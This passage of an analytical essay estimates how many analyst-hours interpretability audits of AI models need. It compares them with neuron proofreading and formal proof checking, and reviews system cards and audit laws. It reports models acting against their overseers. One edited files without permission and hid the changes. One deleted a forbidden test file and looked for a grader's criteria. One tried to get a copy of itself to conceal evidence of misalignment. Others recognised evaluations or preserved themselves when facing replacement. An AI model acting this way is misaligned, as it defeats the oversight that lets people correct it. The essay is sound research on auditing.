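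Expert proofreaders rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons to measure quality. The team had mixed these with 3,106 segments selected for review, many because they looked suspicious, so the experts didn't know which ones were part of the measurement. The first version of the random neurons scored 99.2 per cent against the corrected version, on a measure that counts both missing and wrongly included volume. This is far better than the code reviewers did, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because a missing twig hardly changes a neuron's volume, whereas a single wrong character can break a program.

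The map is least complete at the twigs. The professionals began with the cells that had a detected nucleus in the central brain, then took the remaining pieces in order of size, down to 100 synapses, and after that only those with at least one strong connection. 44.7 per cent of the receiving ends of synapses are attached to a proofread neuron. Raising this to 50 per cent would mean proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments, which would take nearly eight more person-years at one edit each. Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that substantial improvement will require better images and software.

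Leaving out the small pieces makes sense for a wiring diagram, because most strong connections survive. It would be riskier in an audit, where the rarest features may matter most.

The 33 person-years went into a map that doesn't explain what the neurons do. For example, the team found 524 neurons that carry signals from the central brain back to the visual areas, but their function is still mostly unknown.

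### Checking the enormous theorem

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Around 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof that the known list of them is complete, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein declared the proof finished in 1983. Part of the proof was missing, and filling the main gap took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

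The Chinese site 虎嗅网 reported in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that no one had ever read the whole proof from beginning to end. At 400 words a page and 238 words per minute, 15,000 pages take about 420 hours to read, or ten or eleven working weeks, so reading speed was hardly the obstacle. Following the argument closely enough to notice a mistake takes far longer and requires expertise that few people have. Mathematicians had to rely on one another for the parts they had not checked, and Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use the classification to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics. Thomas reported in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* that a group of mathematicians was still part way through rewriting the proof by hand in 2015.

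In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof that a computer can check in full. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, in 24 days. The project had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against basic rules of logic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that translation is the hard part because proofs written for people skip obvious steps that Lean needs. Translating a proof without AI can take people months or even years, according to Scientific American.

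The agents' translation exposed many errors in the published articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of them as minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But 34 were noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 traces the error to a proof that John Walter published in 1986, which relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and repaired the argument with a new theorem.

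The theorem survived, so the specialists who accepted the classification were right about the result. But for nearly 40 years they missed a false step in a central part of the proof. They were among the most careful readers, they had a strict standard of proof to apply, and other mathematicians were building on the work.

The checked version has 43.1 million lines. Reading it at 200 lines per hour would take about 108 person-years, three times the effort that went into FlyWire, and a human reader would probably miss a good deal. No one has to read it, because the kernel does the checking. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is an even clearer case, since no human could check it even in its original form. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof, announced in November 2026, has about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that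 develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed full confidence in the proof the next day.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. When an OpenAI model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, is mathematically well defined, five outside physicists spent about two weeks assessing the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

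In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper and a Lean version of its solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. Anyone who had read the paper to learn why the checked proof works would have been misled. A plausible explanation of a model's behaviour can mislead an auditor in the same way, and the auditor has no checked version to rely on instead.

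### Agreed standards of correctness

Each of these fields has some way to settle whether a checker was right. A reader can answer questions about a passage, and a program with a defect will eventually give a wrong result. A branch in the fly's brain belongs to one cell, even if the images make it hard to tell which. The standard for a formal proof is almost absolute.

There is often no independent answer to check a feature label against. Even the right group for a feature can depend on the prompt, as with the Texas law feature in the Dallas graph. If two analysts disagree about a label, there may be no further fact to settle the question, and agreement is weak evidence that the label is right because both may have read the same unrepresentative examples.

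FlyWire ran into this problem as soon as people began to name the neurons. Its members have contributed 133,700 annotations for 114,209 neurons, and one neuron can have several. One person might label a cell a descending interneuron, while another labels it the giant fibre descending neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues accept that there is no single precise name for every neuron, and they show contributors' names so that users can consult the contributors when annotations conflict. The 99.2 per cent figure applies to the cells' shapes, and the paper gives no equivalent figure for their names.

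Without a standard for correct labels, it is hard to tell how fast an analyst can safely work. Software researchers could set a limit of a few hundred lines per hour because they could count the defects that reviewers found. To set a similar limit for features, researchers would need to know which labels are wrong. Sometimes they can check, as Ameisen and colleagues did by testing addition features against every sum. But no one can list in advance all the cases for a feature that seems to represent deceit or reluctance, whether a person or a language model writes the label.

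The work is also harder to divide. A FlyWire proofreader could correct one cell without understanding the rest of the brain, and the agents could prove one lemma while relying on the exact statements of other lemmas. But a feature's effect often depends on what other features do with its output, so an analyst who saw a batch of features without their connections would probably have given both green features in the grass example the same label.

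The mistakes in the fly brain classification were accidental, and nothing in the brain was there to mislead proofreaders. An auditor cannot assume the same of a model that may have learned to hide a goal. Accidental errors are spread more or less at random, so a sample of 826 neurons is a fair test of the rest, but concealed behaviour might appear only on prompts that the auditors did not think to include.

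Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting a known behaviour in a model before an audit, as in AuditBench. The auditors' final verdict then has a right answer, even if many of the labels they used to reach it do not.

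## Researchers' reports of the time one attribution graph takes

The published figures for how long an attribution graph takes are researchers' remarks about their own work, and almost all come from the Anthropic team that built the tool. Nobody seems to have timed people reading these graphs, as software researchers have timed code reviewers.

### The original figures

Near the end of their March 2025 paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues write that "to a trained eye" the key mechanisms in a graph can stand out in under ten minutes, and that "the overall picture is usually clear within 1–2 hours". Follow-up validation can take more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers published the same day, gives a larger figure of "a few hours of human effort", even on prompts of only tens of words.

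The figures are consistent if they cover different amounts of work. A researcher notices an important path after ten minutes. After one to two hours, the researcher can describe how the main paths combine to produce the output, but may not have run any experiments on the original model. Anthropic doesn't define the end point of the "few hours". The phrase could mean an hour or two of reading plus about as much testing, or it could be a looser version of the one-to-two-hour estimate. It is also unclear whether one person did all the work, or whether the time includes choosing the prompt.

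A few hours is the safer estimate for an audit, because an auditor would want to test an explanation on the original model before reporting that the model has a hidden goal.

Neither figure comes from a timed study. Lindsey and colleagues give their estimate in a passage about how pleasant graph tracing can be when it works, and they don't report a sample of graphs, a range of times or the number of readers. The estimate is probably honest and roughly right for them, since they know the work well, but they also had reason to present their own tool as convenient.

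### Reading and labelling features

The method paper by Ameisen and colleagues illustrates the work with a made-up acronym. They gave their 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". The researcher has to find out how the model produced those letters.

The researcher reads and labels features in an interactive interface. For each feature, the interface lists text snippets ranked by how active the feature was, highlights its activation on each token, and shows the output tokens it promotes and suppresses.

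Some features take much longer to label than others. Ameisen and colleagues found it easy to label the many early-layer features that respond to one word or a few closely related words, and the many late-layer features that promote particular output tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work, and the researcher may have to look at their connections as well as the text examples. An auditor would probably spend a lot of time on these features, because a hidden goal is more likely to involve abstract features than features for single words.

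The researchers sometimes started from labels written by an automated pipeline, but generally found human labels more reliable. They didn't insist on precision, and found that even imperfect labels revealed a good deal of structure. Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe the short labels in their diagrams as very rough interpretations. Accepting rough labels must save a lot of time, because an auditor who had to defend every label would work more slowly.

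### Grouping features and tracing paths

Three features in the acronym graph are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt. All three also have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researcher combines them into one supernode.

There is no fixed rule for grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens, or have similar connections, depending on the claim they want to make. They also include features with several meanings if one meaning fits. For instance, when the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

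Ameisen and colleagues single out this step as labour-intensive and think it probably loses information. They tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce the range of groupings they needed. They also warn that the graphs as a whole require "considerable time and effort" to understand, even after pruning and grouping.

After forming the groups, the researcher follows the strongest edges. In the acronym graph, three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features promote features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these lead to features for saying "DAG". Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym and that an N is already there. The word "National" has hardly any effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing what the model attends to, so their explanation includes a guess about changes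 in attention, which the graph leaves out.

Path length depends on the kind of transcoder. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps in graphs built with a 10-million-feature CLT and 3.7 in graphs built with ordinary transcoders that had the same total number of features. The first public version of Circuit Tracer, a free library for making these graphs, supported only ordinary transcoders. Its users may have needed more time per graph than Anthropic's researchers did, since they had more steps to interpret.

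Reading one graph saves the researcher only some of the work on the next. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used 27 features in the groups that the three explanations share. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten remained after pruning in all three graphs. Someone who had finished the English graph would recognise some of the French one but still have many features to label, even though the two prompts mean the same thing.

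### Testing an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels and groups before measuring the effect of any change to the model, so they cannot adjust the groups to fit the results. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of every feature in a group and measured how the other groups and the output responded. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The group that promotes the partial answer "DA" weakened when they suppressed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", as predicted from the graph.

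To test a CLT feature, the researcher has to decide where to make the change, because the feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues typically try a range of layers and keep the one with the largest effect. They also tend to change whole groups of features at once and check only whether the effects go in the right direction. They call this degree of validation "very coarse".

More precise tests would take longer but would be worth it for some explanations. The team made the same changes in the substitute model and the original and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). The differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graph is therefore a worse guide to effects far from the starting point, so an explanation with many steps needs more testing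 than a short one.

Researchers may also have to return to the graph after a test. The graphs for Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin indicate that features for unfamiliar names make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues expected amplifying these features to make the model decline the question about Jordan too, but it didn't, even at strengths that nearly stopped the model from working properly. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Such a result is useful, but the auditor then has to spend more time on the prompt or report an incomplete explanation.

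The team's study of rhyme illustrates how far the testing can go. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. In the graph, however, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They then carried out a whole series of further experiments:

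- They suppressed the planned words at the line break and added other words in their place.
- They repeated the change at each position in the second line, and found that it had an effect only at the line break.
- They built another graph, for the word "like", and found the "rabbit" features influencing that word too.
- They had the model rewrite the whole line after each change.
- They added planned words in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

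The paper doesn't report how long any of this took, but it must have taken far longer than reading the first graph. Even then, the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. An auditor who wanted to establish that a model plans to deceive would need experiments on a similar scale. One to two hours is a reasonable estimate for getting a good lead.

### Labelling errors in addition

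Ameisen and colleagues plotted each addition feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found numerous mistakes in their labels. They had labeled the "_6 + _9" feature, which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, as representing any sum ending in 5. The mistaken label covers 1,000 of these sums, and the correct one covers 200.

The mistake is easy to understand from the text examples. In a table of astronomical observations, the feature was active where an observation had begun at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the model could get the last digit by adding 9 and 6. A person reading the snippet sees that a 5 comes next but doesn't notice the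 addition unless they know when the journal began.

With the wrong label, a reader would miss a step in the model's calculation. Before applying its threshold, a feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, which can be written p(a) + q(b). For any such feature,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be as well. The feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. So in general, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model first needs features for particular pairs, such as "_6 + _9", which feed into features for the sum. A reader who labels both kinds of feature "sum ends in 5" won't see that the model looks up pairs of digits in a memorised table.

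An ordinary test might not reveal the mistake either. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "_6 + _9" features on 36 + 59, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Under either label, suppression should make the last digit less accurate. To tell the labels apart, a researcher would have to suspect the label already and try a sum such as 32 + 63, which also ends in 5 but should leave the features inactive.

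The team also struggled to distinguish between features that represent rough sizes at different scales. They couldn't always tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or whether those inputs were common in the text they had collected. Both problems seem likely for features that matter in an audit. For example, if most of a feature's snippets come from conversations about medicine, the feature might represent caution about medical advice, or caution in general.

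The reported times don't include the time needed to find errors like these. A researcher could have a clear overall picture after two hours and still have several labels wrong.

### Prompts where the method works

The one to two hours apply only to graphs that turn out to be useful, about a quarter of those the researchers tried. Lindsey and colleagues say this share is difficult to quantify precisely, and they judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. They also chose which prompts to try, whereas an auditor may have to explain a particular answer even if the method does not suit it.

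The time that failed graphs add to each useful one depends on how quickly a researcher can recognise a failure. Suppose three graphs fail for each one that works, and the one that works takes one to two hours. If the researcher can dismiss each failure in ten minutes, the total is 1.5 to 2.5 hours per useful graph. If each failure takes as long as a success, the total is 4 to 8 hours.

Some failures are obvious almost immediately, as when error nodes block the important paths. Lindsey and colleagues report in their 2025 review that this happens in many cases. Other failures become clear only after careful reading. In one example from the Haiku paper, the prompt describes a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The graph contains features for heart failure and acute coronary disease, and either diagnosis would make this a good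 question. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was using the question to decide between the two or was influenced by one of them being immediately life-threatening.

Lindsey and colleagues also list kinds of prompts on which their methods fail. In a long chain of reasoning, for example, there may be no single output token that determines the answer. They had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. That limit is partly due to engineering, but longer prompts can also produce more complicated graphs. When the model takes many internal steps, the tracing loses information at each one. Anthropic acknowledges that modern models reason over thousands of words, and that understanding this reasoning will require better methods and perhaps help from AI. The published hours therefore can't be used to estimate how much time a long conversation would take,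 even if they are scaled by token count.

The estimate also assumes a "trained eye". Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface is fairly complex and takes some time to learn. They consider it one of their most important contributions because they found the raw graph data of little use without it. Their estimate leaves out the time they spent building the interface, learning to use it and training the CLT. A company with its own interpretability team can spread that time over many graphs, but it would probably be significant for outside auditors with two weeks of access to a model.

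Finally, the "overall picture" is simplified. Lindsey and colleagues describe their accounts as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and caution that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For this paper they added a further pruning step, marking key nodes so that the graph kept them, and merged all the error nodes at each token into one. The diagram for the French version of "the opposite of small" leaves out a group of features that predict a word about size, because its effect is weaker. The features for opposites also seem to influence the features for "large" by changing what the model attends to, which the method can't show. These simplifications matter little to someone who wants to know roughly how the model finds the opposite of a word, but they could matter to an auditor, since a concealed goal might have only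 a weak influence on any one answer.

### Later versions of the figure

Patel and colleagues' 2026 paper on automated annotation changes the meaning of the estimate, citing the Haiku paper for the claim that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. The Haiku paper gives the time by which the overall picture is usually clear, and a researcher can get that picture without looking at every node. It makes no claim about full annotation.

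Their own data suggest that people rarely annotate a whole graph. They compared their method with 15 hand-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. On average, the annotators had put 33.7 features into 6.6 groups. The grouped features were about 6 per cent of the roughly 585 in pruned graphs at the setting used for the comparison. To label all 585 in one to two hours, a person could spend only 6 to 12 seconds on each, including the time to read the text examples. Labelling 34 features in that time would allow about two to three and a half minutes each, which is much more plausible.

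Birardi and Paulo (2025) give a slightly different figure in the June 2026 version of *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They report that an experienced circuit tracer needs on the order of two hours per prompt. Their source is a 2025 video panel with four researchers, including Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who led the original work. The figure adds little evidence because it is largely the same people's estimate again.

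Birardi and Paulo also examine the public human annotation of the Dallas prompt, which groups only 21 features into five supernodes. Their Gemma-2-2B graph for the same prompt has 1,182 features. The 21 annotated features carry about 30 per cent of the influence that runs from the words of the prompt to the output.

Even so, the 21 features include some of the important ones. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about cities in the 49 other states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" instead of the correct capital. They suppressed the features their own method had selected for the original state and amplified the human-labelled features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 38 of the 49 states when they used the best combination of groups for each prompt. Random sets of features never produced the change. A brief human annotation can therefore identify features that control an answer,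 which would be enough for some audit questions even though most of the graph remains unexplained.

There don't seem to be any independent timings, though they would be easy to collect. By the time of the 2025 review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, but it is unknown how many of these anyone studied closely. EleutherAI and Goodfire, two other research organisations, had built their own versions of the method. The review describes which mechanisms these groups found, and its findings broadly support the original work, but it doesn't report how long the analysis took. A useful study would give the same set of graphs to several trained readers who had no part in building the tool, record when each of them settled on an explanation, and then test the explanations on the model.

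### Comparison with a research project

Lindsey and colleagues present their estimate as favourable, writing that reading a graph takes "drastically less" time than starting a research project from scratch. In such a project, researchers guess how the model might produce a behaviour, design an experiment to check, and start again if the guess is wrong. The total time is roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the time each check takes, so a mechanism that is hard to guess and slow to test takes a very long time to find. A graph takes more work to set up, but it suggests the hypothesis.

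The rhyme study supports this argument. To find the planning without a graph, the researchers would have had to guess both that the model chose the last word early and that it did so at the line break. They began with the opposite hypothesis. But they concede that they didn't write down their predictions beforehand or run a blinded comparison, and that their claim to have found things they wouldn't have guessed is subjective. They also think simpler tools may be enough once a researcher has a hypothesis.

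The time a graph saves is harder to judge, because the paper doesn't say how long a project takes from scratch. Researchers at the time expected this kind of work to be slow. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) that the core of the field was to understand a single trained model "even if this takes a lot of time", but he didn't estimate how much.

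The two approaches also produce different explanations. Before attribution graphs, researchers had studied how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Lindsey and colleagues report that Goodfire studied the same question with a CLT and an attribution graph, and quickly found interpretable features. One was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year. Goodfire's explanation differed somewhat from the earlier one, largely because many of the features applied only to a narrow range of years. The Goodfire team suggested that graphs for many years might reveal the general rule, but researchers would have to repeat at least some of the reading for each graph.

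## The time that audits of released models get

Tracing a graph takes one to two hours, so the number auditors can trace depends on how many auditors there are and how long they have with the model. Developers publish some of this information in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and outside evaluators add a few details. These documents give dates more often than hours and include little about how many people took part.

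### Testing periods before release

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, received an early snapshot on 22 September, so AISI had at most a week with it before the release. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, also examined a snapshot. Both sent summaries of their first findings for the system card, on what Anthropic acknowledges was "fairly short notice". The card doesn't give the size of either team or the dates of Apollo's access.

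Both summaries describe tests of behaviour. AISI put the model in invented situations, including some where it learns that it will be replaced, and found that it acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4. But 16.6 per cent of the time the model remarked that it was being evaluated, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4. Apollo saw no strategic deception in tasks where other models had strategically deceived up to 12 per cent of the time. It couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, and a few days of behavioural testing did not settle the question.

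Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, gives fuller timings. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as a snapshot did well enough in tests during training. For Mythos Preview, it first set aside 24 hours, in which a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April.

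The 24-hour review missed the model's most worrying behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. In one case, an early version edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the file history. Anthropic says the review missed this behaviour because its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long working sessions, the worst behaviours are rare, few people had access to the model during the review, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. A longer review would have removed the deadline problem but not necessarily the others. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing one.

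Outside evaluators of OpenAI's models have relied on other kinds of access. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes supplementing its usual tests with an AI review of the model's reasoning text and a checklist of questions for OpenAI. The reasoning text helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again combined its own results with reasoning text and statements from OpenAI, including some about how the model was trained. Such access is much quicker to use than a feature dictionary, but an auditor has to trust both the developer's answers and the model's written reasoning.

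By June 2026, OpenAI was also sharing incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of them, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before release can't show whether this has happened, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. More days with a finished model would therefore be a poor substitute for that access.

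### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic's researchers addressed the same doubt when they inhibited Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of being tested. They chose ten SAE features. Four of these, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content", had become more active on misalignment tests as training progressed. The researchers found the other six by methods Anthropic calls ad hoc, such as checking which features were active when the model said it was being tested. They also tried four directions obtained by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another, for example a prompt introducing a real scenario from one introducing a fictional scenario.

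The unaltered model never misbehaved in 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do so, and it mentioned being tested in more than 80 per cent of them. With some of the 14 representations inhibited, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios, less than Sonnet 4's 11 per cent. Inhibiting ten random features produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic does not say how many hours the work took.

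It does give a time for one search through the model's behaviour. An automated tool summarised a substantial share of what the model did in the later stages of training, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked every summary for signs such as distress or an intention to hide information. People then spent "several hours" reading the transcripts this process picked out, along with a small extra sample. They found no clear examples of distress, unprompted deception or surprising harmful actions. They read only a small part of the material, so the conclusion depends heavily on the summaries and on Sonnet 4's judgement.

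The work on Mythos Preview had a wider scope. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and began with a list of concepts that included deception, reward hacking and distress. An automated process found features for these concepts, and the researchers added others that they had noticed in individual transcripts. They then used the features to choose what to read:

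1. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activation of each chosen feature.
2. They flagged a transcript if that activation would fall in the top 1 per cent of a comparison set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed groups where the feature was active for a dull reason, such as a fictional character who lies.
4. People read the groups that looked most worrying.

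In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for the criteria a grader would use to score its work. Anthropic does not report how many features it monitored this way, how many transcripts people read at the last step, or the size of the SAE's dictionary. Coverage therefore cannot be calculated, even though this is one of the most detailed public accounts of interpretability in a real audit.

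The researchers also studied a handful of transcripts closely, including two in which the model covered up what it had done. For this they used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in ordinary language. Its descriptions are quick to read but may include invented details. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file although its instructions forbade changes to test files. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, while the model's written reasoning never did. The researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

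Attribution graphs are not on the card's list of recurring methods. The researchers sometimes estimated which features had most influence on an output, but this is much less work than tracing a whole graph. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, also cites interpretability in discussing the reckless or destructive actions that Mythos 5 sometimes takes. For Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, at least, the researchers mostly began with a behaviour or a named concept and looked for features related to it. They did not try to go through the dictionary feature by feature, which suggests that they did not think this was a good use of their time.

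### Conversion into person-hours

The closest thing to a published budget is Anthropic's statement that the whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview drew on "many hundreds of hours of expert time". In that time, people read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and screened a good part of the model's training. If "many hundreds" means 500 to 1,000, the total is a quarter to half of a person-year, less than a sixtieth of the time people spent proofreading the map of the fly's brain. Two to four people could do that work in the six weeks before the system card came out, although the testing began earlier.

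The other cases require guesses about how many people took part:

| Case | Published information | Assumption | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, whole alignment assessment | "Many hundreds of hours" | 500 to 1,000 hours | 500 to 1,000 |
| Mythos Preview, 24-hour review | About a dozen parallel assessments | One or two people on each, for 8 to 12 hours | About 100 to 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI testing | Access from 22 September | Two to five people for one 40-hour week | 80 to 200 |
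| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading of training transcripts | "Several hours" | One to three people, for three to eight hours | 3 to 24 |

The AISI estimate could be too high or too low. AISI's team may have been larger than assumed, but it probably had less than a full week because it had to send its summary before the release. The estimate for the 24-hour review would change if some people worked on several assessments.

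None of these totals separates interpretability from other work. As an illustration, if a fifth of the Mythos Preview assessment went into studying internals, that would be 100 to 200 analyst-hours, enough to read some 50 to 200 attribution graphs without testing them. In the 24-hour review, the only listed assessment that clearly involved internals was a behavioural audit with the model's awareness of evaluation suppressed. If all twelve assessments took equal time, this one would have taken 8 to 24 analyst-hours.

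These figures reflect how much time developers chose to spend, which can change quickly. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If ten of these staff audited models full time, they would work 20,000 hours a year, at least 20 times the estimate for Mythos Preview. A company of this size could therefore spend more than a few hundred hours on audits.

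It is much harder to say how many hours would have been enough. The 24-hour review is unusual because later events exposed what it had missed, and even there, lack of time was only part of the problem. When an audit finds nothing and nothing goes wrong afterwards, the model may be safe, or the bad behaviour may not have appeared yet. To measure the value of more time, someone would have to audit the same model again for longer and compare the findings, preferably using a model with a planted behaviour.

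### Audit periods in law and in proposals

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. In July 2026 its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York already had safety and reporting rules but did not require an independent audit every year. The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

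The auditor has to check whether the company complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The company must provide all reasonably necessary materials, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The act sets no minimum number of hours and does not mention model internals. Because the rules require companies to follow their own frameworks, an auditor would presumably have to check any interpretability work that the company promised in its framework. If the company promised none, the auditor could comply with the law without examining any of the model's features.

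The law may at least improve the public record. Each audit report must list the people involved, the methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Readers might then learn how many people worked on an audit, though not how long they spent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers in general, in which an independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's evaluations and risk reports. The emphasis there is also on documents.

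In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes more demanding rules. He calls for legislation built on five principles, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

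At 40 hours a week, a wait of 60 to 90 days gives one person about 340 to 510 hours. A team of ten would have 3,400 to 5,100 hours, or 1.7 to 2.6 person-years, roughly three to ten times the estimate for the Mythos Preview assessment. But the wait restricts what a company can do with a model and does not require anyone to study its internals. The tests that Amodei would make mandatory cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Interpretability would fit his purpose, since he writes that losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his September essay named interpretability among the fields that would benefit from a slower pace.

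Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. The model can still help with safety and security research once the company judges it safe to use internally. Mynavi News says the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model. In that time, ten people working on nothing else would have 800 hours, about as much as the whole Mythos Preview assessment took. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

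Another of Amodei's principles would replace a fixed testing period with outside evaluators who work inside each frontier company and have access similar to an employee's. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. One full-time evaluator would contribute 2,000 hours a year, at least twice the estimate for Mythos Preview, and could follow a model through training instead of receiving a snapshot a week before release.

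Evaluators could use that time to read features only if the companies gave them enough access. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property. To trace a graph, an evaluator would need the model's internal activity and a trained SAE or transcoder. A company might be especially reluctant to share these because they describe in detail how its product works.

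## Calculations of what auditors can cover

A company could give its auditors a trained dictionary, full access to the model and years to work, and they would still have to decide how much to read. The size of the job follows from a few multiplications. Some of the inputs are published figures, and others are assumptions that readers can replace with their own:

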